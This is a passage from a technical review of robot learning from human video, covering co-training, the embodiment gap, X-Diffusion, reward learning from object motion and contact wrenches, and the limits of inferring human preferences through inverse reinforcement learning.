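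The sample is small, with 20 trials per policy in familiar conditions and 20 in unfamiliar ones. In one comparison in new scenes, flow prediction without human actions succeeded in one of ten trials and action prediction in none, a difference of a single success. Li, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their policies did not learn new kinds of movement from people. For example, a policy that could fold a T-shirt could not learn to fold shorts from human video.

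A policy that predicts the scene can still learn incidental behaviour, because it also has to predict the person's actions. *Ego Guidance* (2026) avoids this by using no human actions. It uses human video only to train the prediction of future image features, and it trains the part of the network that outputs actions only on robot data. The robot therefore can't directly copy human movements, whether useful or not.

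Irrelevant footage can still harm a policy trained on both human and robot data. *Ego Guidance* started with 3,976 hours of everyday video from the Ego4D collection and cut it into five-second clips. Training on all of it gave worse results in simulation than robot data alone. Removing clips with too much camera motion left 1,893 hours and helped slightly at most. A second filter kept only clips with a clearly visible hand. The remaining 975 hours, about a quarter of the original, gave better results than robot data alone in the later part of fine-tuning. Stricter filters brought no further benefit.

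These filters don't check whether the hand is doing anything useful, so a clip of the man rubbing his hands together would pass. The improvement may come mostly from discarding footage in which nobody handles anything, which is much easier than recognising an unnecessary step.

*Ego Guidance* also found that adding more human video, up to 1,500 hours from another collection, helped when test conditions differed from training. When the amount of video was fixed, more varied scenes, objects or interactions did not consistently help. On a real robot, its policy succeeded in 20 of 50 trials, compared with 22 of 50 for π0.5. This comparison shows little about the effect of human video because it did not include a version of the policy trained without it.

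### Do the representations become independent of the body?

Kareer and colleagues propose that their results arise because varied pretraining leads the network to represent a task the same way whether a person or a robot performs it. As evidence, they plot the network's internal features using t-SNE, which shows long lists of numbers as points in two dimensions and tries to keep similar ones close together. With no pretraining, human and robot examples form separate groups. As pretraining becomes more varied, the groups overlap more and the benefit from human data grows.

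The plots are weak evidence that the features are independent of the body. Suppose each example has 100 features. One is +1 for a person and −1 for a robot, and the other 99 vary randomly with variance 1. The average squared distance between two examples is 198 if they come from the same kind of body and 202 if they don't. A t-SNE plot would therefore mix people and robots thoroughly, even though a single feature identifies the body every time.

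A better test would be to train a simple classifier to tell human features from robot features. The claim would be much stronger if the classifier failed. The plots also average the first 200 outputs of the network, which Kareer and colleagues say correspond roughly to the task. Overlap there could mean that the network recognises egg sorting in both cases, which is useful but would show little about how it represents movement. Pretraining also improves a model in many other ways, so the overlap may accompany better transfer without causing it.

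Li, Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern with another plotting method. Human and robot features stayed apart when the policy learned only from actions and came together when it also predicted the scene. However, when Li, Prakash and colleagues tested EgoBridge, an earlier method that explicitly pushes human and robot features together, it averaged only 16.6%, compared with 14.7% for the same kind of network without that push. EgoBridge matches features by comparing actions, which may be unreliable when people move so differently from the robot.

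The task results are more informative than the plots. A robot that had never sorted eggs by colour learned to do so from human demonstrations, so some learning transferred between bodies. But that transfer only requires a shared representation of which egg belongs in which carton. A representation completely independent of the body would be a disadvantage, because a policy needs information about which body it is controlling to choose a grasp.

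Zheng and colleagues also describe what their model learned as independent of the body. They tested this on a second robot with shorter arms and three-fingered hands, and human pretraining raised success by over 30 percentage points on both tasks. This is reasonable evidence that the pretraining helps with more than one kind of hand. However, the model had also trained on data from that robot and had separate adapters for it.

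### Why the findings differ

The disagreement is partly about whether enough data will close the embodiment gap without special treatment of each body. The table compares policies that use the same action output for people and robots.

| Study | Human recordings | Starting point | Effect of adding human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kareer and colleagues | Repeated demonstrations of the test task | Varied robot pretraining | Clear gain |
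| Kareer and colleagues | The same | Little or no robot pretraining | No gain |
| Li, Prakash and colleagues | Natural cooking | Pretrained image encoder | 12.0% to 17.5%, within the margin of error |
| Li, Yin and colleagues | Natural handling of a cup | Small network for one task | Worse |
| Li, Yin and colleagues | Handling of a cup in the robot's manner | The same | Better |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because the shared policy that failed on cooking videos had no robot pretraining, and Kareer and colleagues also found no benefit without it. They varied the pretraining while using the same recordings, and the cup experiment varied the person's behaviour while using the same network. Each change made a difference on its own. Having the demonstrator closely imitate the robot may even make up for a lack of pretraining, but the evidence for this comes from one task.

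The videos also differed in content. Kareer and colleagues recorded people doing the same task in the same room where they later tested the robot, while the cooks were doing other things in other kitchens. This may matter more than how tidy the recordings were, since the 145 hours of laboratory video in the cooking study gave less than half the success rate of the natural videos.

EgoScale seems to be an exception, because it improved greatly using natural video without varied robot pretraining. The order of training is a more likely explanation than careful alignment between human and robot data, to which Li, Yin and colleagues attribute such successes. Alignment doesn't explain the rise from 0.30 to 0.71, which Zheng and colleagues measured without the aligned stage. Fine-tuning on robot data alone comes last and can replace human ways of moving with the robot's, whereas in co-training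 the human examples influence the policy until the end. A hand with 22 joints also differs less from a human hand than a two-finger gripper does.

The evidence that scale helps robots recognise situations and choose the right step is therefore clearer than the evidence that it helps them move. The missing experiment would combine natural, unfiltered video with a model as thoroughly pretrained as π0.5, on tasks where people and robots need different grasps. If a shared policy still improved, separate decoders would appear to solve a problem specific to small models. If the policy began to hold cups sideways, more data of the same kind would not be enough.

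## Human actions the robot cannot perform

Retargeting and co-training both rely on the robot having a motion close enough to the person's, but sometimes it has none. The survey *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out that mapping a hand onto a simpler gripper can turn several human motions into the same robot command, and that some human motions have no feasible robot version.

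### The error that more demonstrations cannot remove

*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why a learned policy falls short of the demonstrator. Optimisation error occurs when training fails to find the best available policy. Finite-sample error comes from having a limited number of demonstrations. Misspecification error occurs when no policy available to the robot behaves as the demonstrator does, for instance because the robot's body or sensors differ from the demonstrator's. The favourable results for behaviour cloning described earlier assume that misspecification error is zero.

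For an algorithm that compares all the available policies with the demonstrations, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

V_E − V ≤ 3T · min ‖d_π − d_E‖₁ + (roughly) T · √( (ln|Π| + ln(1/δ)) / N )

V_E and V are the expected total rewards of the demonstrator and the learned policy, with each step's reward between 0 and 1. T is the effective length of the task, N is the number of recorded steps, and Π is the set of policies the robot can execute. The distribution d_π describes how often policy π encounters each situation and takes each action there, and d_E does the same for the demonstrator. The minimum is reached by the executable policy closest to the demonstrator.

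N appears only in the second term. Suppose the task has 50 steps, the closest executable policy differs from the demonstrator about 1% of the time (a distance of 0.02), and the two logarithms add up to 10. Ignoring the constants hidden in "roughly", the bound is as follows:

| Recorded steps | Distance term | Sampling term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
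| 10,000,000 | 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

The robot's actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. A one-armed robot that clamps the jar in a vice shares almost no actions with the man, so the distance is close to its maximum of 2. This makes the first term of the bound about 300, although the whole task is worth at most 50, and the robot may still open every jar. The distance counts every difference in behaviour because the algorithm doesn't identify which differences matter.

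Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore also analyse inverse reinforcement learning with a measure that takes rewards into account. In the states the demonstrator visits, it compares the largest improvement any action could bring with the largest the robot's own policies could bring. The difference is ε_Π. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the bound on the lost reward contains the term H · ε_Π, where H is the number of steps. The other terms shrink with more computation. If the reward depends only on the lid and the jar, a robot with its own way of opening jars could have a small ε_Π, so the choice of what to imitate affects how much reward the robot loses by having a different body.

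Finding the best executable policy can still be very hard. The first algorithm has to compare every pair of policies, which is impossible for neural network policies. Without further assumptions, the number of trials needed can double with every extra step of the task, even if the robot can question the demonstrator.

### States the robot cannot reach or continue from

Starting practice runs from states in the demonstrations can speed up inverse reinforcement learning. In simulation, a robot learning to unscrew a lid could begin with it almost off and learn the last turn first. This works well if the robot can behave like the demonstrator, but having a different body causes two problems.

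The robot may be unable to reach a state the person demonstrated. For example, a humanoid might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point without being able to jump high enough to get there. The robot may also reach a state but be unable to continue as the person did. A robot arm can bring a peg close to a hole but fail to insert it because it lacks the person's sense of touch. In both cases, practising what the person did next wastes time and may worsen the policy in states the robot does reach.

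Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze where a barrier blocked only the learner from taking the demonstrator's route. The learner solved the maze when it started practice from states visited by the best policy it could execute, but not when it started from the demonstrator's states. In other simulations, they changed the lengths of the robot's limbs and the ranges of its joints so that it could not adopt the demonstrator's postures. Starting from states suited to its own body also sped up learning in these simulations.

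These experiments favour the method somewhat, because the starting states came from a policy that had already solved the problem, which an engineer would not normally have. The theory suggests that mediocre demonstrations from the same kind of robot, which are easier to obtain, could be used instead. They help to the extent that they cover the states a good policy for that robot would visit, so an expert human demonstration may be a less useful starting point than a clumsy robot one.

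### Checking feasibility before and during training

Unlike a teleoperator, someone recording with a hand-held gripper gets no feedback on what the robot can do. *FeasibleCap* (2026) provides this feedback by checking during the recording whether the target robot could follow the motion. If it could not, the demonstrator gets visual and touch warnings. The system stores the result for each frame and leaves the recorded motion unchanged. It needs a known target robot and a cooperative demonstrator, so it can't help with existing video.

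*Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026) uses two learned models of the robot to estimate whether it can perform a recorded movement. An inverse model estimates which command would produce the movement, and a forward model predicts the result of that command. If the prediction differs greatly from the recording, the robot probably cannot perform the movement. However, errors in the inverse model can significantly worsen the policy.

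Which actions are feasible also changes as the robot learns, so a fixed test applied at the start could reject a movement that the robot could perform after practice. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) estimate feasibility from the movements the robot has already made, and accept more demonstrations as it gains experience. They tested the method on simulated walking and on a real four-legged robot that reached for and grasped an object.

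### X-Diffusion: using human actions only at high noise

Even an infeasible demonstration contains useful information. If the man grips the jar from the side and the gripper has to come from above, his motion still indicates where the jar is and that the hand should go there. Pace, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *X-Diffusion*, try to keep this rough guidance and discard the grip. They build on the diffusion policy, which learns to remove noise from actions. The method has five steps:

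1. Convert human and robot recordings to the same format, consisting of the position and rotation of the hand or gripper and how far it is open. For a person, the grasp point lies midway between the tips of the thumb and index finger.
2. Add increasing amounts of random noise to every recorded run of actions A, producing A¹, A² and so on up to pure noise.
3. Train a classifier to estimate, from a noisy action Aᵏ, the noise level k and the current situation s, the probability c(k, Aᵏ, s) that the action came from the robot. It sees human and robot examples equally often.
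4. For each human action, find the lowest noise level k* at which this probability reaches 50%.
5. Train the policy on robot actions at every noise level, but on each human action only at levels k ≥ k*.

The last step gives the loss

L = L_robot + Σ 1[k ≥ k*(A)] · ℓ(A, k)

where the sum runs over human actions and noise levels, ℓ is the usual error in removing noise, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

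Noise can hide the difference in grip while leaving the destination recognizable. Suppose the man's hand ends up 10 cm lower than the gripper would, and the jar stands on the left or right of a tabletop, at positions 60 cm apart. The table gives the best possible accuracy of a guess based on one noisy hand position, assuming noise is the only source of error.

| Typical size of the noise | Human or robot? | Jar on the left or right? |
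|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 99% | 100% |
| 10 cm | 69% | 99.9% |
| 50 cm | 54% | 73% |

At 50 cm, the action gives very little information about whether the man or the robot performed it, but it still gives some about where the jar is. The policy can therefore use the man's actions to learn which way to go and the robot's demonstrations to learn how to grip.

The threshold in step 4 could let some actions through too early. With 10 cm of noise, the classifier would still misclassify 31% of the man's actions as the robot's, and the rule as written accepts the first noise level at which this happens. By chance, the noise could admit a sideways grip.

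The classifier measures whether an action resembles the robot's demonstrations, not whether the robot can perform it. If all the robot demonstrations approach from the right, it will classify a feasible approach from the left as human. Measuring resemblance could help filter out incidental behaviour, although Pace and colleagues did not test this. A brow wipe that lifts the hand by 50 cm would still be fairly easy to recognise with 50 cm of noise added, so it would affect only the roughest stage of the policy's motion, if at all.

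### What the X-Diffusion trials can support

The experiments used a single robot arm and five tasks: closing a drawer, putting a pan on a plate, pushing a plate between a knife and fork, hanging a mug on a rack, and standing a bottle upright. Each task had 5 robot and 100 human demonstrations, and each policy had 10 trials per task. X-Diffusion had the highest success rate on every task. Pace and colleagues report an average gain of 16%, which they describe as a gain over unselective co-training and manual filtering in the abstract, but over a range of earlier methods in the introduction.

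X-Diffusion filtered human demonstrations by hand, replaying them on the robot and discarding the ones that failed, about half. A policy co-trained on the remaining demonstrations performed better than one co-trained on all of them, so the infeasible demonstrations were making the policy worse. The paper's own method performed better than both, without the trial runs that a method such as Demo-SCORE requires.

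The X-Diffusion paper concludes that its method extracts useful information even from infeasible demonstrations. That is plausible, but X-Diffusion differs in two ways from training on the filtered set, which leaves those demonstrations out. It brings them back at high noise, and it also stops using feasible demonstrations at low noise if they don't look like the robot's. Nearly all the human demonstrations had some mismatch, so the second change could matter as much as the first. Applying X-Diffusion to the filtered set alone would separate the two effects.

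Fifty trials per method are also too few to measure a gain of this size precisely. If two policies succeeded in 60% and 76% of 50 trials each, the standard error of the difference would be about 9 percentage points, and a 95% interval would run from roughly −2 to 34 points. With only ten trials per method on each task, a single trial changes a task's success rate by 10 points. X-Diffusion's lead on all five tasks is stronger evidence, because if it and the filtered policy were equally good and ties were impossible, this would happen in only one of 32 experiments on average. The evidence therefore favours X-Diffusion, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

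Performance also tended to improve more on tasks that used more human data, and the classifier admitted more of it for the mug and pan tasks than for the bottle task. This suggests that X-Diffusion limits the harm from mismatched demonstrations more than it turns them into good ones.

### Copying what happened to the object

The other response is to copy the effect of the person's motion and let the robot find its own motion by reinforcement learning. *Co-World Model for Human-Video-to-Robot Transfer via Co-Constructed Shared Latent Dynamics* (2026) gives a criterion for when this is legitimate: a human action and a robot action can replace each other if their predicted effects differ by no more than a tolerance that depends on the task.

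Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration*, start from one video with depth measurements. They scan the object and the room to build a simulation, then track the object's position and rotation through the video. At each moment t, the simulated robot receives the reward

r = exp( −α Σᵢ ‖ G kᵢ − O kᵢ ‖ )

Here k₁, k₂ and k₃ are three points fixed to the object, G maps them to their positions in the video, O maps them to their current positions, and α sets how quickly the reward falls. With the points 10 cm from the object's centre, shifting the object by 2 cm gives a total error of 6 cm. Turning it by 30 degrees around one of the three axes moves two of the points by 5.2 cm each, for a total error of 10.4 cm.

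The method uses only one pose of the human hand, from just before the object starts to move. Each simulated run begins with the robot's hand near that pose, so the robot doesn't have to discover how to approach the object. When the researchers also rewarded the robot for following the hand's whole path, it learned more slowly and performed no better in the end.

They tested the policies on a real arm with a four-fingered hand, on seven tasks with 10 trials each. Average success was 67 percentage points higher than for replaying the retargeted human motion, 55 points higher than for a replay adjusted to the object's position, and 68 points higher than for behaviour cloning. The cloning baseline was weak, since its 30 demonstrations were all variations on the same noisy video. But the gains over replay are large, and one task clearly shows that they came from adapting the motion to the robot's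 hand. The person had lifted a plate with the ring and little fingers before grasping it, while the robot's much larger hand tilted the plate with its ring finger and clamped it between the other two.

That task also shows that copying only an object's final position may not be enough. The plate lay flat and was too large to grasp, so the person first tilted it up against a wall. A simulated robot rewarded only for getting the plate close to its final position tried to move it straight there and got stuck. When the robot followed the plate's whole path instead, it used the wall.

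*X-Sim* (Dan, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) uses no hand motion. It trains a policy in simulation to move the object through the recorded positions, films the successful runs with varied virtual cameras and lighting, and trains a diffusion policy on those images. On five tasks with 10 trials each, its average task progress, which gives partial credit, was about 30% higher than with methods based on hand tracking. Retargeting the hand relative to the object worked well on the kitchen tasks, where people and robots moved similarly, but broke down on the tabletop tasks, where the robot could not perform the human motion. Effect-based learning therefore seems worth the extra effort mainly when the robot's body forces it to move differently from a person.

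In one task, a robot that learned from three human videos, totalling one minute, succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 70% when it learned from ten minutes of robot demonstrations. Each rate comes from 10 trials, so the difference is two successes. The comparison also leaves out the time needed to scan the objects and the scene.

### When touching the right place is not enough

Rewards based only on the object's motion give the robot little guidance before it has a working grip. Some methods therefore also reward it for touching the object where the person did. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* that the location of a contact does not determine its effect. For example, if a box has a hinged lid 20 cm deep, pushing up on the lid's front edge with 10 newtons produces a turning force of 2 newton-metres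 about the hinge. Pushing the same edge straight towards the hinge with the same force produces no turning force, so the lid stays shut.

Their method, CHORD, compares contacts by the forces and turning forces they could apply. A contact at position p with force f produces the wrench

w = (f, p × f)

which has three numbers for force and three for torque. Human and robot contacts may differ in number, so the method does not match them one by one. For each of many fixed directions b in this six-dimensional space, it computes the strongest push available from any contact:

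σ(b) = max over contacts of b · w

The robot gets a high reward when its values of σ are within a tolerance of the person's, and a penalty for missing or extra contacts. Because the recordings contain no forces, every contact force has the same standard size. The comparison therefore describes which way the person could push, and the robot has to learn from the simulation how hard to push.

Zhu and colleagues changed only the contact reward in an experiment with 60 simulated tasks. The table uses the stricter of their two success measures.

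| Contact reward | Success | Average error in the object's pose |
|---|---|---|
| Wrenches | 89.4% | 5.1 cm |
| Contact positions | 78.0% | 7.6 cm |
| None | 61.2% | 14.4 cm |

This is fairly strong evidence that wrenches help. An adapted version of Lum and colleagues' method scored 56.9%, but these tasks included hinged objects and multiple objects, which the method was not designed to handle.

On 1,831 simulated tasks, with a separate policy for each, CHORD succeeded 82.12% of the time. The success criterion is loose, allowing an object to be almost 15 cm and 40 degrees from where it should be. Zhu and colleagues found that it agreed well with people's judgments of success, but it could still count a lid almost 15 cm from its jar as correctly placed. On a real two-armed robot, running the learned actions without feedback succeeded in 5 of 5 trials on each of four tasks and 3 of 5 on turning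 a plate in the hand. Five successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 55%.

CHORD also depends on clean recordings. When contact data from ordinary video was too noisy to compare, the researchers instead rewarded the robot for a grip that could resist pushes in any direction. This reward ignores how the person pushed, and using that information was the method's main advantage.

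Copying effects also filters out a hand rub or a brow wipe, since neither moves the jar. The robot may still copy a pause, because Lum and colleagues reward it for having the object in the right place at the right time. Dan and colleagues' method moves on to the next position once the robot reaches the current one, which should skip most of a pause. But if the man habitually slides the jar aside before opening it, both methods would copy the slide.

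A person still has to choose which effect the robot should reproduce. For round objects, Lum and colleagues drop or move the reference points so that spinning the object doesn't affect the reward. Doing this for a lid would reward only the upward movement, not the twist. If the simulation also lacked a screw thread, the robot would learn to pull, and the real lid wouldn't move. Some of their policies did fail because they exploited inaccuracies in the simulation, such as wrong friction. Learning also can't help a robot whose motor is too weak to loosen the lid by any method.

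### Work that remains on each robot

A policy that has learned a feasible motion still has to run on a particular robot. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys what engineers can reuse across robots and what they have to redo. The paper uses "embodiment gap" to mean the distance between a reusable model or dataset and its execution on the target robot. This gap includes engineering work as well as differences between bodies.

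The first step is calibration. If a policy commands movements of 1 cm, a robot that executes ten commands per second moves its hand at 10 cm per second. A robot that executes twenty commands per second moves its hand at 20 cm per second and hits the jar harder. The cameras and coordinate systems also have to match, or the gripper will close next to the lid instead of on it.

Contact is harder to standardise across robots than movement. The same downward movement presses with different force depending on the gripper's shape, its material and the robot's controller. A model that receives a description of the robot's joints can correct for arm length, but that description doesn't include how much a rubber fingertip slips on glass. Touch sensors can detect the slip, though the same reading may mean something different on another robot.

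Recovery concerns whether the robot stops safely, tries again, or needs a person to reset the scene after the lid slips. Lum and colleagues report that training in simulation with random pushes can teach a policy to retry. Deciding when to stop is separate and can involve the controller and a supervising system as well as the policy.

Domae and colleagues sorted 21 groups of methods by where the main work remains, and put none under safety and recovery. This is weak evidence that safety and recovery are neglected, because each group was put in only one category and all three researchers agreed on that category for only 10 groups. Their check of published reports gives stronger evidence. For seven of nine groups, they could not find how often people had intervened or how often the robot had needed to recover. For three, the setup or calibration was not described well enough.

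The methods in the table below also needed preparation that their success rates do not include.

| Method | Preparation for the experiments |
|---|---|
| Pace and colleagues | Five robot demonstrations per task and two calibrated cameras |
| Lum and colleagues | Scans of the object and scene, a calibrated camera and live object tracking |
| Dan and colleagues | Scans of the objects and scene, plus ten real runs for the version with extra visual calibration |
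| Zhu and colleagues | Simulated models of the objects and motion capture of the real robot and objects |

Domae and colleagues propose that researchers plot performance against the amount of work done on the new robot, such as the number of demonstrations. The plot would distinguish a method that reaches 80% after five demonstrations from one that needs 400. They also recommend reporting resets, interventions and the causes of failures, since a slipping gripper calls for a different remedy from a jar that the arm cannot reach.

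## Inferring preferences from behaviour that includes habits and mistakes

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) distinguishes two uses of inverse reinforcement learning. One is to infer a reward function only to reproduce a task, such as opening a jar, which a robot can do even if it misjudges the demonstrator's motives. The other is to learn what the demonstrator wants, so that a machine can act for them in other situations. Identifying the motives correctly matters much more for this second use.

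A robot learning to open a jar can ignore the man's brow wipe because the lid comes off without it, but the wipe may matter if the robot is learning his preferences. He may well want a dry brow, in which case a helpful robot would open a window. He may also wipe it out of habit and get nothing from it, or wipe it at a bad moment and lose his grip on the lid. The robot therefore has to separate what a person wants from how the person chooses, where before it had to separate the task from incidental behaviour. Overimitation raises the same question, since someone who copies a useless step may or may not care about it.

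### The noisily rational person

Every method that infers preferences from behaviour has to assume something about how preferences produce behaviour. If the learner assumes that people always choose the best action, it has to conclude from a single wipe that wiping was the best thing to do. The usual alternative is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

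Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible. The sum is over all available actions a′. The number β represents the person's rationality. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at a very high β they almost always choose the best action. If one action's Q is one unit higher than another's, the person is exp(β) times as likely to choose it.

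As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, economists call the same formula multinomial logit. Economists interpret the randomness differently, assuming that the person chooses the best option but knows things the analyst cannot observe. The wipe might therefore be the right choice for someone who can feel the sweat. Rawat and Rust also describe a large-scale use of these methods, in which a system inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and its recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%.

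An invented example shows how a learner would interpret the brow wipe. At each choice, the man either wipes his brow or keeps unscrewing, which has a value of 0. His rationality is 2. The probability that he wipes is

exp(−2) / (1 + exp(−2)) = 0.119 if wiping costs him one unit

exp(1) / (1 + exp(1)) = 0.731 if wiping is worth half a unit to him

The learner starts with a 10% probability that he values wiping. After it sees one wipe, Bayes' rule gives

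(0.1 × 0.731) / (0.1 × 0.731 + 0.9 × 0.119) = 0.41

A wipe at the next choice raises the probability to 81%, and a third raises it to 96%.

Occasional wipes do not mislead this learner if it also counts the times he kept unscrewing. With two wipes in ten choices, the probability that he values wiping falls to 0.03%. The result also depends on how rational the learner assumes he is. With β set to 0.5, two wipes in a row would raise the probability only to 20%, because someone that careless would wipe fairly often anyway.

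The calculation goes wrong when the errors are not independent. If the man has a habit of always wiping twice, the second wipe adds no information and the probability should stay at 41%. A stronger habit causes a worse problem. Suppose wiping lowers his utility by one unit, but habit makes him wipe in 73% of his choices. The learner assigns a prior probability of 30% to this habit, 10% to his valuing wiping, and 60% to neither. The habit and the preference predict the same behaviour, so the odds between them stay at the three to one set by the prior, however long the learner watches. Their probabilities approach 75% for the habit and 25% for the preference.

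### Why simple explanations do not help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is general. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it includes all of the person's biases and errors. A pair explains the observed policy π if

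p(R) = π

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) assumes that the learner already knows a person's policy π perfectly, including what the person would do in situations the learner has never seen. Even then, every possible reward function fits the person's behaviour, because for any reward function R there is a planner (a mapping from reward functions to policies) that ignores R and always produces π.

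That planner looks contrived, so one might tell the learner to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Unfortunately, some absurd explanations are very short:

- **The man wants nothing.** His reward is always zero, and his planner produces the same movements regardless.
- **He wants exactly what he does.** He gets a reward of 1 for each action he takes and would get 0 for any other, and his planner picks the highest immediate reward.
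- **He wants the opposite of what he does.** He gets −1 for each action he takes and would get 0 for any other, and his planner picks the lowest immediate reward.

These absurd explanations are short because they can reuse the simplest pair that explains the behaviour. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces π, so a program for π needs to be only slightly longer than the program for the pair. Each absurd explanation adds only a few instructions to the program for π. If the simplest pair took 1,000 bits and all the extra instructions took 50, each absurd explanation would take at most 1,050 bits.

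Any sensible explanation of a person's behaviour can be reversed and still fit that behaviour. Suppose a man removes a lid because he wants it off and plans fairly well. Someone who wants the lid to stay on, but whose planner does the reverse of what a sensible one would do, behaves identically. The two explanations differ by little more than two minus signs, one on the preference and one on the planner.

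These explanations call for very different behaviour from the robot. If the man wants exactly what he does, the robot should copy everything, including the brow wipe, which amounts to behaviour cloning. If he wants the lid to stay on, the robot should keep the jar shut.

The proof shows only that the absurd explanations come close to the minimum length. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the true explanation happened to be the shortest by 50 bits, the prior would favour it enormously. The proof also assumes a programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly, and somebody could design a language in which the true explanation has the shortest code.

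Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much longer than the absurd ones, because a realistic planner would have to specify human biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and one person may give different answers on different occasions. The conjecture seems plausible, since nobody has found a short and accurate description of human error. Even if it is false, the reversed explanation is still a problem, because it is about as long as the true one.

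More varied behaviour would not solve this, because Armstrong and Mindermann's learner is already given what the man would do in every situation. IRL also has a better-known ambiguity, in which several reward functions make the same behaviour optimal, and watching an optimal person in enough different environments can resolve much of that one.

The learner needs an assumption about the person's reward function or planner that it cannot derive from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

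One possible source of evidence about a person's preferences is how they reach a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confident manner, that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, but for different reasons. If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read the steps that led to her decision, provided the variable names meant what they seemed to mean. With a human brain, someone would first have to work out what the internal signals represent.

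### When the choice model is slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a model such as noisy rationality and hope that small errors in it cause only small errors in the inferred preferences. Such errors are another form of misspecification, in which the model misrepresents how the person chooses rather than what the robot can do. In a 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate worked out which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data.

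| Model the learner assumes | What it has to get right | How the person may really choose |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy rationality | The best policies | Any way that takes the best actions most often in every situation |
| Noisy rationality | The ranking of all policies | Noisy rationality with a different β |
| Perfect rationality | Either of these | No other way |

(The result for the best policies also assumes that the person takes every action with some positive probability, which matters little for most algorithms.)

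The condition for finding the best policies holds when a person makes the better choice most of the time. A man who wipes at 12% of his choices, although wiping is the worse option, still satisfies it. The condition fails for any harmful habit that he follows more often than not. If rubbing his hands slows him down and he does it before every jar, the learner will conclude that he prefers to rub them.

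A wrong value of β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If he wipes in 73% of his choices, a learner that assumes β = 2 infers that a wipe is worth half a unit, and one that assumes β = 0.5 infers two units, but both conclude that he likes wiping. β changed the answer a great deal in the earlier calculation because that learner had little data and could consider only two values for a wipe.

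A robot sometimes needs to know how a person ranks the alternatives, as well as which policy is best. If it cannot open a jar, for example, it has to know whether the person would rather have a different jar or a broken one. The robot can be sure of this ranking only if the person is noisily rational in exactly the form it assumes.

No standard model is robust to a wrong account of what actions lead to, or to a wrong discount rate, γ, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The 2022 paper required the learned policies to be exactly right, and it suggested that a nearly correct γ would presumably give nearly correct policies. Skalse and Abate (2024) then measured the size of the error in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and found that this is not guaranteed.

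The reason is that a learner can change a reward function in the following way without changing the behaviour it predicts:

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and Φ can assign any number to each state. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.9 and sets Φ to 1,000 when the man has just dried his brow and to 0 otherwise. He then gets 900 for drying it and loses 1,000 one step later, when he goes back to the lid. The discounted total is 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so no recording can rule out this version of the reward. If his real discount rate is 0.89, however, the total is 900 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 10, and a robot that used the inferred reward with that rate would treat each wipe as worth ten extra units. With Φ at 10,000 the error would be 100 units. Because Φ can be any size, even a tiny difference in γ can produce a large error.

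Skalse and Abate measure errors with a distance that ignores changes of this kind and differences in scale. It is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 when they are opposites. They prove that the learner cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 if there is any error in γ, however small. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and unrelated rewards would be at 90, so the paper slightly overstates the result when it describes rewards at this distance as nearly orthogonal, or almost unrelated.

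Small errors in the observed behaviour can be even worse. For any choice model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including noisy rationality, a tiny change in the observed policy can produce an error close to 1 in the inferred reward. In the brow-wipe example, a man who gains 0.001 units from wiping does it in 50.05% of his choices, and one who loses 0.001 units does it in 49.95%. A learner would need about a million observations to tell them apart.

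A 50.05% chance of wiping could come from a man who barely cares about wiping, in which case a mistake hardly matters, or from one who gains a full unit from wiping but chooses almost at random, with β = 0.002. Whether the mistake is serious therefore depends on his rationality, which the learner cannot observe.

These are all worst cases. The discount example uses a very odd reward function, and a learner could rule such functions out. If the learner considered only rewards for a single event, such as the lid coming off, it could not add the bonus and the penalty, and a wrong γ might do no harm. But this works only if the man's true reward function is among those the learner considers, which it isn't if he also cares about his brow.

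### Putting known biases into the model

Psychologists have documented many systematic errors in how people make decisions, and a learner can include these errors in its model of their choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and biases together. Its models allow for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too much weight to rewards they can get very soon.

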